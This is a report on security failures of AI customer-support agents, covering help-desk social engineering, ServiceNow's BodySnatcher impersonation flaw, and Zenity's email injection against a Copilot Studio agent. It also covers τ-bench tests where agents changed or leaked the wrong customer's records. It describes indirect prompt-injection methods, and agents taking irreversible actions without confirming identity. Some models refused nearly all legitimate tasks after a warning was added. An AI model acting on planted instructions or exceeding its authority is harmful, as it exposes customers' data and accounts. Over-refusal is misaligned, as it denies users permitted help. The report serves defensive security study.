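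Cognizant answered that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services" and that it had performed them reasonably. It also called Clorox's own cybersecurity inept, CPO Magazine reported. This defence could matter even if the transcripts are accurate, because the extracts Clorox selected can't show how much of the loss came from the resets and how much from weak defences inside Clorox's network.

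In March 2026, the judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue, according to Atkins (2026) in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The ruling did not establish that Clorox's allegations are true. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since then.

### How people and AI agents compare

Support staff are inconsistent. When the hackers phoned Twitter, some employees reported the calls to the company's fraud team and at least one believed the callers. An attacker can keep calling until somebody agrees, but a story that works on one employee may fail on the next. Software applies a fixed rule the same way to every request. A working address check would reject every mismatched request, while Meta's broken one let strangers in. Language models can respond differently to the same request on different tries, so a company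 loses much of the benefit of consistency if it leaves the decision to the model instead of the code around it.

People also handle one call at a time, while software can serve thousands of users at once. Human staff could still have handled the Instagram total. If each request took ten minutes, 20,225 requests over 44 days would occupy about ten people working eight hours every day, and a company of Meta's size could easily employ that many. The difference matters more in a sudden surge, when callers to a busy help desk have to wait, which slows attackers too, but an automated tool can serve everyone immediately.

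The Twitter callers put some pressure on staff, using personal information about employees and a technical fault that many of them really had. If the Clorox transcripts are accurate, that caller hardly needed to apply pressure. Criminals can also bribe or threaten employees, which has no obvious equivalent with an AI agent, but prompt injection can make a model follow instructions that a person would recognise as absurd. Both are vulnerable to repeated attempts. An attacker loses little when a call is refused, as BTW Media points out, and employees may not realise that several calls belong to one campaign. An AI agent that starts each chat afresh has the same weakness, and an attacker can try it far more often.

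People can notice that something is odd without being told what to look for. Twitter got its first clue to the attack from employees who reported strange calls, according to CPO Magazine. Their reports did not stop it, and DFS did not specify what the fraud team did with them. Twitter shut the hackers out a little over a day after the first calls, compared with 44 days at Meta. The comparison makes Twitter's staff look better than it should, because bitcoin appeals from some of the world's most famous accounts would have exposed the attack anyway. Software can compare every request the company receives and find a pattern that no single employee would see, but Meta's slow discovery suggests that somebody has to decide to look for it.

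AI agents should be easier to audit than support staff, because a company can log every tool call along with the conversation that led to it. Help desks can also keep good records, as the Clorox transcripts suggest, but staff can falsify them. Two former Twitter employees said that some contractors got around the company's access logs by filing fake support tickets as an excuse to spy on users' accounts, TechCentral reported. An AI agent would not have that motive to falsify records. Its logs may still be little help after a takeover, since a stranger's request can look just like the owner's. A company also needs records of what the intruder did next. Twitter could say how many inboxes its hackers had opened, but Meta could not say what its intruders had seen.

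### Whether AI changes an old problem

There is a good argument that AI adds little to the risk. At Twitter and Instagram, strangers used the company's authority over accounts that were not theirs, and Clorox alleges that intruders gained access to its network in a similar way. The second approver that DFS recommended for Twitter's staff would be just as useful for an AI agent. Human failures can also be extremely expensive. Clorox blames $380 million of damage on a few phone calls, and no comparable figure has emerged for the Instagram takeovers. Intruders might also have got in if Meta had given the same job to a poorly supervised call centre.

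The opposing argument is that scale and repetition make a familiar weakness worse. Twitter's hackers had to research employees, deceive four of them and get past a second login check before they could change a single account. Instagram's attackers directly used a tool that Meta had opened to the public. They took over as many as 20,225 accounts, about 155 times the number targeted at Twitter. Once the method reached Telegram, people with no skill at deception could use it too. Any user can exploit a flaw in an automated tool until the company fixes it, without having to deceive another help-desk worker each time.

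However, the gap between 130 and 20,225 accounts overstates the difference. The teenager behind the Twitter attack claimed to be able to take over any account at will, and the group had only about a day to do it. Twitter had already created a large-scale risk without any AI by giving more than 1,000 employees access to powerful tools. The Instagram total also does not isolate the effect of a language model, since an ordinary web form could have had the same fault.

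The evidence therefore supports the argument about scale mainly as it applies to automation in general. When a company lets the public trigger account changes without a human in between, one mistake can affect far more people before anyone intervenes. If the system uses a language model, an attacker may also manipulate the model into making a change that the surrounding code fails to block. The Twitter and Clorox cases involved no language model, and if Meta's explanation is correct, the Instagram takeovers did not depend on manipulating one, so none of the three cases shows how often such manipulation would succeed.

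## ServiceNow: an email address accepted as proof of identity

Clorox had outsourced its employees' password resets to a help desk. The software company ServiceNow gives the same kind of work to AI agents. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, found that ServiceNow's AI platform would let an outsider impersonate any employee of a customer using only the employee's email address and a secret that ServiceNow had reused for every customer. Costello named the flaw BodySnatcher. An attacker would not have needed to deceive staff or manipulate a model.

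### What ServiceNow's agents do inside companies

Employees use ServiceNow to report a fault, order equipment or request software. The platform stores each request as a record, called a ticket, along with records of user accounts and their permissions. ServiceNow (2026) reported about 8,800 customers at the end of 2025 and said more than 85% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, used its software.

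ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, works out what an employee wants and then follows a script that a developer wrote for that task, such as resetting a password. Employees can reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. The newer AI agents, which ServiceNow sells as Now Assist, can plan their own steps and choose which tools to use.

In February 2026 Juergen Lindner of ServiceNow announced an agent for first-line IT support that would reset passwords, unlock accounts and set up software. Lindner wrote that AI was already handling 90% of first-line tickets at ServiceNow's own help desk. By May the company had extended its agents to HR, finance, legal, procurement and security work, and Fortune (2026) reported that they could complete whole processes without a person stepping in.

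Lindner told security teams not to worry, because the agent would inherit its permissions from its assigned group and follow the customer's approval rules. These controls limit what a user or agent may do, but they depend on the platform identifying the user correctly, which it failed to do in BodySnatcher.

### How account linking failed

When an outside chat program connects to ServiceNow, the platform has to determine whether to trust the program and which employee is using it. ServiceNow's new connections for AI agents used a fixed secret to identify the program, then automatic account linking to identify the employee. Linking matches the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account, which spares them a second login. It can be reasonably safe if the chat program has already authenticated them.

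According to AppOmni, both parts were weak. The secret was identical at every customer, so anyone who learned it could pose as a trusted program at any company where the new connections were active. The linking step then required only an existing user's email address, with no password or second factor, and treated everything that followed in the conversation as coming from that user.

Two-factor authentication and single sign-on (one company-wide login for many services) did not protect customers who had set them up, because those checks happen at login and account linking skipped that step.

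Unlike Instagram's recovery tool, ServiceNow's linking step matched the supplied email address to an account. But the match proved only that the outsider knew the account holder's address, which is often printed on a business card. The step sent no code or link to that address, so the outsider never needed access to the mailbox.

### What the agents made possible

Costello considered the impersonation a fairly minor risk on its own. The old chatbot could do only what its scripts allowed. At worst, an impersonator could send support staff a message in a trusted colleague's name, but would not see the reply.

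The same connection also gave access to AI agents. ServiceNow had supplied an example agent with the application, and one of the agent's tools could create records anywhere in the database. Since accounts and permissions are records, the tool could create a new user and make that user an administrator. Costello demonstrated this on a test system, starting without a login and finishing with a working administrator account. An attacker who did the same to a real company could have reached almost everything it stored in ServiceNow, which may include health records, financial data and Social Security numbers. Costello's demonstration used an agent that ServiceNow had already installed, although The Stack reported that the flaw let attackers create rogue agents.

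A customer could be exposed without ever having used the example agent. Costello found that an agent could run as long as it was active and the apparent user had the necessary permissions. People had generally believed that someone first had to deploy the agent to a suitable chat channel.

The record-creating tool asked for confirmation before each change, but it accepted the answer from the same conversation, so an impersonator could approve their own request.

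The other safeguards didn't help because they came after the platform had accepted the outsider as an administrator. The permission check correctly confirmed that this administrator could create accounts. The agent was acting in a user's context, as OWASP recommends, but it was the wrong user's context. Even a model immune to prompt injection would have done the same, because the request looked like an ordinary instruction from someone entitled to give it.

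Checks on the quality of an agent's work also don't establish who made the request. ServiceNow's help-desk agent scores its proposed answer before acting and passes the ticket to a person if the score is too low. This can catch a bad solution to an employee's problem, but an answer to an impostor's request can also score well.

Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even with the identity check broken. If the example agent had only been able to update tickets, no one could have used it to create an administrator. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", although the attack began with impersonation.

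### What happened to customers

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it and emailed customers on 30 October. Its immediate response was to replace the shared secret and remove the example agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the update went to most of the systems ServiceNow hosts. ServiceNow also supplied updates to companies that run the software on their own servers and to hosted customers with unusual configurations. AppOmni told hosted customers that they did not need to do anything, but this may not have been true for those with unusual configurations.

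ServiceNow disclosed the flaw publicly on 12 January 2026, 74 days after the fix, under the identifier CVE-2025-12420. Until then, only customers could read its advisory. Costello told The Stack that ServiceNow said it had waited to give customers with their own servers time to install the update. The public entry appeared two days before AppOmni planned to publish its findings.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. ServiceNow assigned that score itself, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The US government's vulnerability database, in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, repeats ServiceNow's score without adding one of its own. AppOmni listed these versions:

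| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The only disagreement is over the first affected version of the AI agents application, which ServiceNow gives as 5.0.26.

No attacker is publicly known to have used BodySnatcher against a customer. ServiceNow said it had no evidence of exploitation before the October patch, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 January. But an attack could have been hard to spot, because the platform would probably have logged the intruder's actions under the real employee's name.

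It is also unclear how many customers were exposed. The number is lower than the total of 8,800, because the flaw depended on an AI application that not all of them had installed. AppOmni said that nearly half of its own customers in the Fortune 100 used Now Assist and Virtual Agent. Costello told The Stack that criminals would need to break into only a few of the largest companies to reach most people's data.

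In a separate event in June 2026, outsiders did query some customers' systems through a connection that required no login. According to TechInformed, ServiceNow believed they were security researchers or customers doing their own research, and the researchers said they had kept no data. Cory Michal, AppOmni's chief information security officer, urged caution about that explanation. ServiceNow did not disclose how many customers were affected or what kinds of information the outsiders had queried.

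### Agents that pass tasks to one another

Costello had already published another finding about ServiceNow in November 2025. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find one another, and an agent that lacks the right tool can hand part of a task to one that has it. AppOmni found that ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team when a customer deployed them to the same chat assistant. ServiceNow also made each published agent discoverable to its teammates by default.

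Costello tested what an employee with few permissions could do with this. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on in every test. In one, he used a low-level account to plant instructions in a support ticket, which an administrator then asked an agent to process. The agent followed the instructions and called on a more powerful agent, which copied a confidential ticket into one that the low-level account could read. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user administrator rights.

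This was indirect prompt injection, and it worked because the agents ran with the permissions of the person who had started the conversation. ServiceNow had correctly identified that person as an administrator, but the instructions came from somebody else. With BodySnatcher, the instructions came directly from the person in the conversation, whom the platform had misidentified.

A confirmation step is therefore more useful against the planted instructions than against impersonation, because an administrator who asked for a ticket to be categorised may notice a request to copy a different one, while an impersonator will agree to it. AppOmni recommended requiring confirmation for any tool that changes records or sends email. It also advised customers to divide their agents into small teams, so that an agent with harmless tools could not call on one with dangerous tools.

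ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the agents were working as intended. It clarified its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* (early 2026). Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". This finding, too, came from a researcher's tests, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, classes it as "risk research, not an incident report".

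### Who should set safe defaults

ServiceNow's position is that it supplies the controls and customers decide how to use them. In its *Agentic AI security and governance*, the company promises that agents operate securely "within the boundaries you define". Customers can restrict who may start an agent and what data it may reach. They can also make an agent undiscoverable to others, according to ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*.

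There are good reasons for this approach. A bank and a hospital will want different agents to cooperate, and ServiceNow cannot know every combination that would be dangerous. Cooperation is also much of what customers pay for, since it lets specialised agents complete a job that none could do alone. ServiceNow also chose some cautious defaults, including turning off a setting that would have let agents skip confirmation for tools that normally required it.

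Costello argued that communication between agents should be off until a customer turns it on. He told AdExchanger that the only real fix was to involve a human, which would undermine the automation. That claim seems too strong, because AppOmni's own advice about separate teams would limit the damage without a person approving every action. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it benefits when customers worry about them.

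Even so, Costello has the better argument about the default. A company that wants its agents to cooperate will notice if they don't, and can turn the feature on. But ServiceNow groups the agents automatically and, according to AppOmni, often without users realising it, so a company that doesn't want them to cooperate may never discover that they do.

ServiceNow's responsibility for BodySnatcher is clearer, since it chose the shared secret and supplied both the weak linking rule and the overpowered example agent. Costello told The Stack that customers' hands are "quite tied" when a vendor's own agents are at fault. ServiceNow did let customers require a second factor for account linking, but few would have had reason to check a connection that came with the product. AppOmni warned that the script that links the accounts must also carry out the extra check, so changing a setting is not enough.

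Costello said that when a company builds its own agents, the vendor can do little more than provide documentation and warnings, and the company could recreate the same weakness. He advised customers to review new agents before deploying them and to remove unused ones. ServiceNow's management tools flag agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

ServiceNow has since narrowed the permissions of at least one agent. The agent, which orders items from a company's internal catalogue, had been running some of its tools with every role held by the user who invoked it. An attacker could therefore have used prompt injection to place orders with a senior employee's permissions. ServiceNow listed this as a fault in a release note for its help-desk product and restricted the agent to two roles. Customers who install the update get the narrower permissions without configuring them.

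## Support agents that disclosed customer records

Looking up a customer's record needs authorization just as a password reset does, even though it doesn't change the account. If a support agent shows the record to a stranger, the company can't take the information back, and the customer may never find out. People who lose an account to a takeover usually find out when their password stops working.

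An agent limited to read-only access can still disclose customer records, because its tools can read every record their login covers. Google's developer guide *Safety and Security for AI Agents* explains that read-only permission prevents a tool from altering a database, whatever the model outputs.

### Zenity's copy of a McKinsey agent

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build AI agents with little programming. One of Microsoft's showcase examples was a customer-service agent, built by the consulting firm McKinsey, that looked up customers' details and forwarded their requests to the right employee. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how researchers at the security company Zenity attacked a simplified copy they had built. They presented the results in August 2025.

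The copy could read an internal file called "Customer Support Account Owners" and customer records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. The researchers used prompt injection in emails to get the agent to send them data from both, without any employee having to click on or approve anything. The file had only about 10 rows, but Zenity estimated that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. The agent sent dozens of complete customer records, as many as would fit in one email.

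No real customer lost data. Zenity attacked its own copy of McKinsey's agent, which it had connected to a Salesforce test environment, according to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025). The experiment therefore doesn't prove that McKinsey's agent would have leaked records. But Zenity says McKinsey had also set its agent to respond to email from anyone and connected it to databases of customer information.

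On a page promoting its own protection for Copilot Studio, Zenity calls the demonstration agent "misconfigured" because it had privileged permissions and untrusted people could use it. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told Mitchell's readers that this kind of hijacking "is not a vulnerability you can fix". Both can be true, because a company may be unable to block every prompt injection but can still decide which records the agent may read and whom it may email. Bargury similarly said in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's 2026 announcement that the work was to "contain what a fooled agent can reach".

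Zenity also counted Copilot Studio agents that were open to the internet. SecurityWeek reported over 3,000, while Mitchell reported over 3,500 and said Zenity considered them wide open to similar attacks. Neither reported how many of them could read customer records. A public agent that only answers questions about opening hours has little to leak, as Eurostar's chatbot showed, so the count is a poor guide to how many customer databases were at risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called Zenity's findings sobering but warned that security researchers often exaggerate.

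### What Microsoft changed

Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft's fix, issued on 24 April, stopped the attack from working more than three months before Zenity presented it.

Microsoft did not tell Zenity exactly what it had changed. Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a filter that blocks likely prompt injections before they reach the agent. If so, the fix made the agent harder to fool but did not change its access to customer records. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to be wary of blocking known attack phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. In December 2025, the security company Tenable published a test in which a Copilot Studio travel agent leaked sensitive data and cut a price from $1,000 to $0. This supports Zenity's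 warning that the fix would not stop every injection, although both companies sell security products.

Microsoft's later advice focuses more on access. Microsoft (2026) lists ten common mistakes with Copilot Studio, including letting anyone use an agent without logging in and letting the model choose who receives an email. Another is running an agent on the login of the employee who built it, which gives every user that employee's access.

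Microsoft says that Copilot Studio's tools use the end user's login by default, and that builders see a warning if they switch to their own login. But it also says in the same post that certain tools use the builder's login by default, so companies need to check each one.

Microsoft also describes how easily a well-meaning support employee can create the problem. The employee connects a help-desk agent to internal customer tables so that it can give better answers, and turns off authentication because only colleagues are supposed to use it. Microsoft says this simple agent has more than half of the ten weaknesses on its list, and that the security team may get no alert that it exists.

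### Sage Copilot's invoice lists

In January 2025, Sage Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions about a company's finances inside Sage's accounting software, disclosed business data without anyone attacking it. Landymore, in *Accounting Firm’s AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others’ Financial Records*, cites a source who told the technology news site The Register that a customer had asked for a list of recent invoices and the assistant returned data from other customers' accounts along with the customer's own.

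Sage described this as a "minor issue" that had shown "unrelated business information" to a very small number of customers. It said, "At no point were any invoices exposed."

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an assistant could list amounts and names from invoices without showing anyone the invoices themselves. Sage did not say what the unrelated information was. A list of who owes a business money could be useful to a competitor or a fraudster even without the invoices.

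Sage took the assistant offline for several hours that Monday. IsDown's *Outage in Sage* (2025), a copy of Sage's status notice, shows that customers in the UK and Ireland could not use Copilot from 11:50 to 17:47 on 13 January. The notice gives no reason, but the date and length match the shutdown that Sage acknowledged.

The number of customers affected was probably small partly because the product was still in early access, which had begun in December. On 27 January, two weeks after the shutdown, Sage announced in *Sage Expands Access to Sage Copilot in the UK* (2025) that general release would follow in March. The company credited early users with helping refine the assistant but did not mention the disclosure.

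Sage's published statement did not explain the cause. Landymore linked the incident to the difficulty of controlling AI models and to the data used to train them. Training data is an unlikely source for a list of recent invoices, which the assistant would normally have to fetch from live records. The mistake could have come from a database query that failed to limit the results to one customer, or from a program that stored one customer's results and then gave them to another. In either case, the model may have accurately summarised data it should not have received.

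The customer who received the data reported the problem. The businesses whose data appeared in the answer had no obvious way to discover the disclosure.

### A Dialogflow chatbot that exposed its neighbours

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. In July 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed that someone who controlled one chatbot could take over others in the same project, the unit in which a company groups its Google Cloud resources.

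The flaw affected chatbots that used Code Blocks, an optional feature for adding custom code. According to Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), Google ran the code for all such chatbots in a project in one shared environment, without properly isolating them. An attacker could read customers' conversations with the other chatbots and make those chatbots ask customers to re-enter their passwords. Customers would have seen the request come from the company's genuine chatbot.

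The attack required permission to edit one of the affected chatbots. According to The Hacker News (2026), the realistic attackers were therefore a malicious insider or someone who had broken into a developer's account. The flaw was still a serious risk for companies that relied on separate editing rights for each chatbot. In a hypothetical case, an insurer lets a contractor edit a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours, but not the claims chatbot. The contractor could have used the flaw to read what customers told the claims chatbot about their medical treatment.

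Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Google told Axios that it had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers did not need to do anything (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Varonis also knew of no attacks, but said that it and Google recommended checking past changes to chatbots for anything suspicious. Varonis found that the logs available to customers did not record the tampering itself, so the lack of known victims is less reassuring than it would be with complete logs.

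Google had fixed a separate flaw in the same product in March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) describes a missing authorization check that could have let a user with certain roles take over a whole project. In both cases, Google did not enforce a limit on what someone with partial access could reach.

### One login for every customer

Zenity's agent could read all the customer records in its test database, regardless of who emailed it, because it used a service login, which belongs to the software instead of a person. The Dialogflow flaw had a similar effect, though it involved shared code instead of a shared database login. Control of one chatbot exposed data from many customers. Sage's mistake would also fit an assistant with access to every account, though Sage has not confirmed this.

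A service login is simple to set up because the company needs only one set of credentials for the agent. Google considers it suitable when all users have the same level of access, as they might with a shop's product catalogue. With invoices, however, each customer should see only their own.

OWASP recommends instead that the agent act with the authority of the logged-in customer. The database then refuses any request that the customer could not have made directly. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* gives the same advice for most agents that work closely with a user, and warns that an agent with its own service login is prone to becoming a confused deputy.

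A company can also keep the service login and have its own software limit each query to the current customer. This is often easier when customers have website logins but no individual database accounts. It is less robust than having the database check each customer's authority, because a programmer who forgets the limit in one tool exposes everyone's records through that tool.

A cloud provider's defaults can give an agent broader access than its developer intended. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the default permissions for agents on Google's Vertex AI platform could give an attacker privileged access to data in a cloud customer's project. Google Cloud now offers agent identities that different programs do not share by default, which helps keep one agent's access separate from another's. A single agent serving thousands of customers still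 needs a way to keep their records apart.

### Why an instruction is not enough

Suppose Anna is customer 17 of an online shop and Ben is customer 18. The shop tells its support agent to show customers only their own invoices. Anna logs in and asks for her recent invoices, and the model writes a tool call to fetch them.

If the shop relies on the instruction alone, its program runs whatever query the model requests, using a database login that can read both customers' records. A safer program takes the number 17 from Anna's login session, where the model cannot change it, and adds it to the database query as a condition. It also blocks any tool call that names a different customer.

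| What the model requests | Result with only an instruction | Result with a limit in the query |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices for customer 17 | Anna's invoices | Anna's invoices |
| Recent invoices, with no customer number | Everyone's recent invoices | Anna's invoices |
| Invoices for customer 18 | Ben's invoices | No invoices, and a record of the blocked request |

The model might leave out the number by mistake, or Anna might get it to request Ben's invoices. The limit works equally well in both cases because it does not depend on why the model made the request. Without the limit, Ben's invoices enter the model's input, and the shop has to rely on the model not to repeat them.

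In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) call such instructions "soft constraints". Prompt injection can get around them, and their effect can change when a developer edits the instructions or updates the model. Even a model that almost always follows them would make mistakes at scale. If a hypothetical agent made 50,000 lookups a day and requested the wrong customer's records once in every 10,000, it would do so about five times a day. A correctly written database condition would block all five requests.

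Blocking a mismatched request is better than silently correcting it because blocking alerts the shop to a problem. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several attempts to succeed. Logs should also record which customer the agent was serving because, as Google points out, every action taken through a service login otherwise appears to come from the agent.

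A limit in the query can still fail because of flaws elsewhere in the system. ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw would have defeated it, because the platform would have treated the impostor as the real employee. The limit also would not prevent a program from storing Anna's results and later showing them to Ben. An agent that acts with the customer's authority can also have more access than it needs. For example, a customer may be entitled to see ten years of payments when the agent needs only the latest invoice.

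An agent that answers email from strangers has no login session to take a customer number from. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For an unknown sender, this would mean no access to customer records. An agent like McKinsey's could still sort the email and forward it to an employee, who could open the customer's record separately, but it could not answer questions about an account until the sender had logged in.

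### How leaked details help an impostor

Many companies check a caller's identity by asking for facts from the customer's record, such as a postal address or the amount of a recent payment. These questions are useful only while other people don't know the answers. Suppose a shop's AI agent has shown one customer, Anna, an invoice belonging to another customer, Ben. Anna can tell the shop's support staff the invoice number and amount, which may make them more willing to change the email address on Ben's account to hers. She can then request a password reset.

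Read-only agents can't change an account, but they can contribute to account takeovers by disclosing details that help an attacker pass identity checks. The same details may also work at other companies that ask similar questions. They are harder to replace than a stolen password, since a customer can't change the amount of an old invoice and is unlikely to move because of a leaked address.

Matthew Radolec of Varonis told Axios that attackers could have used the Dialogflow flaw to obtain passwords, insurance information or financial data for later attacks. Clorox says its help desk did not ask the caller for details such as an employee number, but those questions would not have stopped someone who had found the answers in leaked staff records.

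None of the three cases in this section has been publicly linked to a later account takeover. Such a link would be hard to establish, because a company may not know where an impostor got the correct answers to its identity questions.

If a support agent reads out a fact about a customer, the company can reduce the risk by not accepting that fact as proof of identity. A one-time code sent to the address on file is safer because knowing the customer's details doesn't help an impostor receive it. After a disclosure, the company should also stop accepting the exposed details from anyone claiming to be an affected customer. It can identify those customers only if it has kept a record of what the agent read.

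## Tests of support agents that look up and change customer accounts

For the incidents above, we know how many victims there were but not how many requests the same systems handled correctly, so we can't calculate an error rate. Researchers can measure one by testing AI agents in a simulated shop, where they know who each customer is and what the database should contain at the end. In these tests, agents changed strangers' accounts while trying to help customers, even though no attacker was involved.

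### The simulated shop in τ-bench

Much of this research uses τ-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) that Shunyu Yao and three colleagues released in 2024. In its retail setting, an AI agent works for an online shop with 500 invented customers. The agent has tools to find customers, read their orders and make changes such as cancelling an order. Its standing instructions are the shop's written policy.

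Another language model plays the customer, using a short note about who it is and what it wants. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reprints the rest of the customer model's instructions, which are to write one line at a time, give only the information each step needs, and say it doesn't remember if asked for anything that isn't in the note. The agent therefore has to ask questions, as support staff do.

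Under the shop's policy, the agent must establish the customer's identity before it changes anything. It can do this with an email address, or with a name and zip code. It must also summarise any irreversible transaction and get the customer's explicit agreement.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the correct final version and scores the task 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A score of 0 can mean that the agent gave up or that it cancelled another customer's order. An agent can also score 1 after breaking the policy, because the database can end up correct even if the agent skipped the identity check or read out somebody else's address.

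τ-bench doesn't test impostors either, since the simulated customer really is the person in the note. Its identity rule would be weak protection in a real shop, where plenty of people know a neighbour's name and zip code. The retail tasks concern orders and deliveries instead of passwords, so they are better evidence of whether an agent picks the right account than of how it handles account recovery.

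### Two customers with the same name

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested what happens when two customers share both a name and a zip code, which no two customers in the original shop do. For each of 87 retail tasks, they added a second customer with the same name, city and zip code as the one in the conversation, but a different street, email address, payment method and set of orders. They ran the tasks with 13 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, for a total of 1,131 conversations per version of the test.

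τ-bench's own lookup tool returns only the first customer who matches. When the added customer came first in the database, the agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in 23% of conversations. In 211 of these 262 conversations, the agent had not questioned whether it had the right account. In 93% of conversations, the agents told the requester something found only in the other customer's records, such as an order number, an email address or a full street address. They completed 10% of the tasks, compared with 65% when there was no second customer.

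The requester had given a true name and zip code, which the shop's policy accepted as identification, and was asking about their own orders.

When the added customer came second in the database, the same tool caused no wrong-account changes or leaks. If two real customers had the same name and zip code, the tool would always open the same account for both, so one of them would get the other's.

The 23% may understate the risk for other kinds of request. The added customer had none of the orders that the requester asked about, so an agent in the wrong account often found nothing to cancel, which was a clue to the mistake. An agent asked to change an email address would get no such clue, because every account has an email address. Zhao and colleagues did not test requests of that kind.

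Two of the latest models available when the tests ran in October 2026 made the same mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of its 40 conversations, and GPT-6.1 sol did so in 7 of its 40.

### Showing every match, or hiding part of it

Zhao and colleagues then varied what the lookup tool returned. In these runs, the simulated customer could give their street address if asked. The results for the first three lookups are averages over both database orders.

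| What the lookup returned | Wrong-account changes | Leaks of the other customer's data | Other customer's street named | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the street partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| One account, after checking the street | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

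The column for leaks excludes cases where the agent named only the street. With no second customer, the agents completed 66.0% of tasks.

Showing agents every matching account cut wrong-account changes by about two thirds. In most of the remaining cases, the agent had at least raised a doubt about the account before changing it. However, agents often opened both customers' profiles to tell them apart, then repeated what they had read. An agent can leak data this way and still get a high completion score. In an earlier set of runs with the full list, where the customer had not been given a street address, 192 of the 497 completed tasks included a leak.

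Those earlier runs also show that a clarifying question can't establish which customer is asking if the agent supplies the possible answers. In 67 of the 86 conversations with a wrong-account change, the agent made such a change after asking about the account. The simulated customer had no email address in its note and often picked one that the agent had listed.

The masked list hid part of each house number but left the street name visible. Agents named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of conversations, almost six times as often as with the unmasked list, because they read out both partly hidden addresses so that the customer could choose. A company that masks records has to hide everything it doesn't want repeated, because the agent may read out whatever is left.

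With the street check, the tool did not show the agent either account until the customer had given a street that matched one of them. This made wrong-account changes and leaks impossible as long as the customer answered truthfully, so the zeros in the table were guaranteed. The extra question could have reduced completion, but no model fell more than six percentage points below its own score in the shop without a second customer.

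### Why a better model can't see a hidden record

Zhao and colleagues prove that no model can solve this problem if the tools hide the second customer. If every permitted lookup gives the same results whether one record matches or two, any model is equally likely in both cases to make a change before asking its first question. The agent chooses its first step before seeing any lookup results. If that step returns the same result in both cases, the agent has the same information when it chooses the next step, and so on until it asks a question or makes a change.

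When the lookup results differ slightly between the two cases, α₁ and α₂ can also differ, but by no more than the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of results.

The proof also applies to any safeguard a company adds that relies only on the same information, such as a stricter prompt or a second model that reviews the agent's actions. These safeguards can make the agent ask questions more often, but they will do so equally for customers with and without a namesake.

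To keep agents from changing the wrong customer's account, Zhao and colleagues added a warning to every lookup result saying that other customers might also match, and a sentence to the shop's policy saying that such a result did not authenticate anyone. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol stopped changing the wrong account, but only because they made almost no changes. In the shop without a second customer, their completed tasks fell from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80.

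In a separate experiment with 36 older models and 16 short tasks, how often the models acted on an ambiguous request depended heavily on what the lookup tool returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Across all 16 tasks, the models acted in 80% of runs when there was one matching record. When there were two, they acted in 79% of runs if the tool returned only the first, 54% if it returned the first and a count of two, and 20% if it listed both. All of these actions were irreversible, and the models took them without asking which record the user meant.

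Three newer models, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, never acted when the tool counted or listed a second record. When it counted the record, they opened it every time. But when the tool returned only the first match and gave no warning, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Newer models are evidently much better at following up a warning, so it is more worthwhile for the tool to give one.

The user's own statements also affected the older models. In another task, the user asked the agent to deactivate Maria Gonzalez's account and said she had no projects, though the database showed one. Across tasks of this kind, stating the false claim reduced the rate at which models acted from 67% to 28%. But when a user wrongly said that only one record matched the request, the rate rose from 65% to 78%. The models seemed to check claims about records they had opened and trust claims about records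 they had not. The experiment did not cover claims about who owns an account, which matter most in account recovery.

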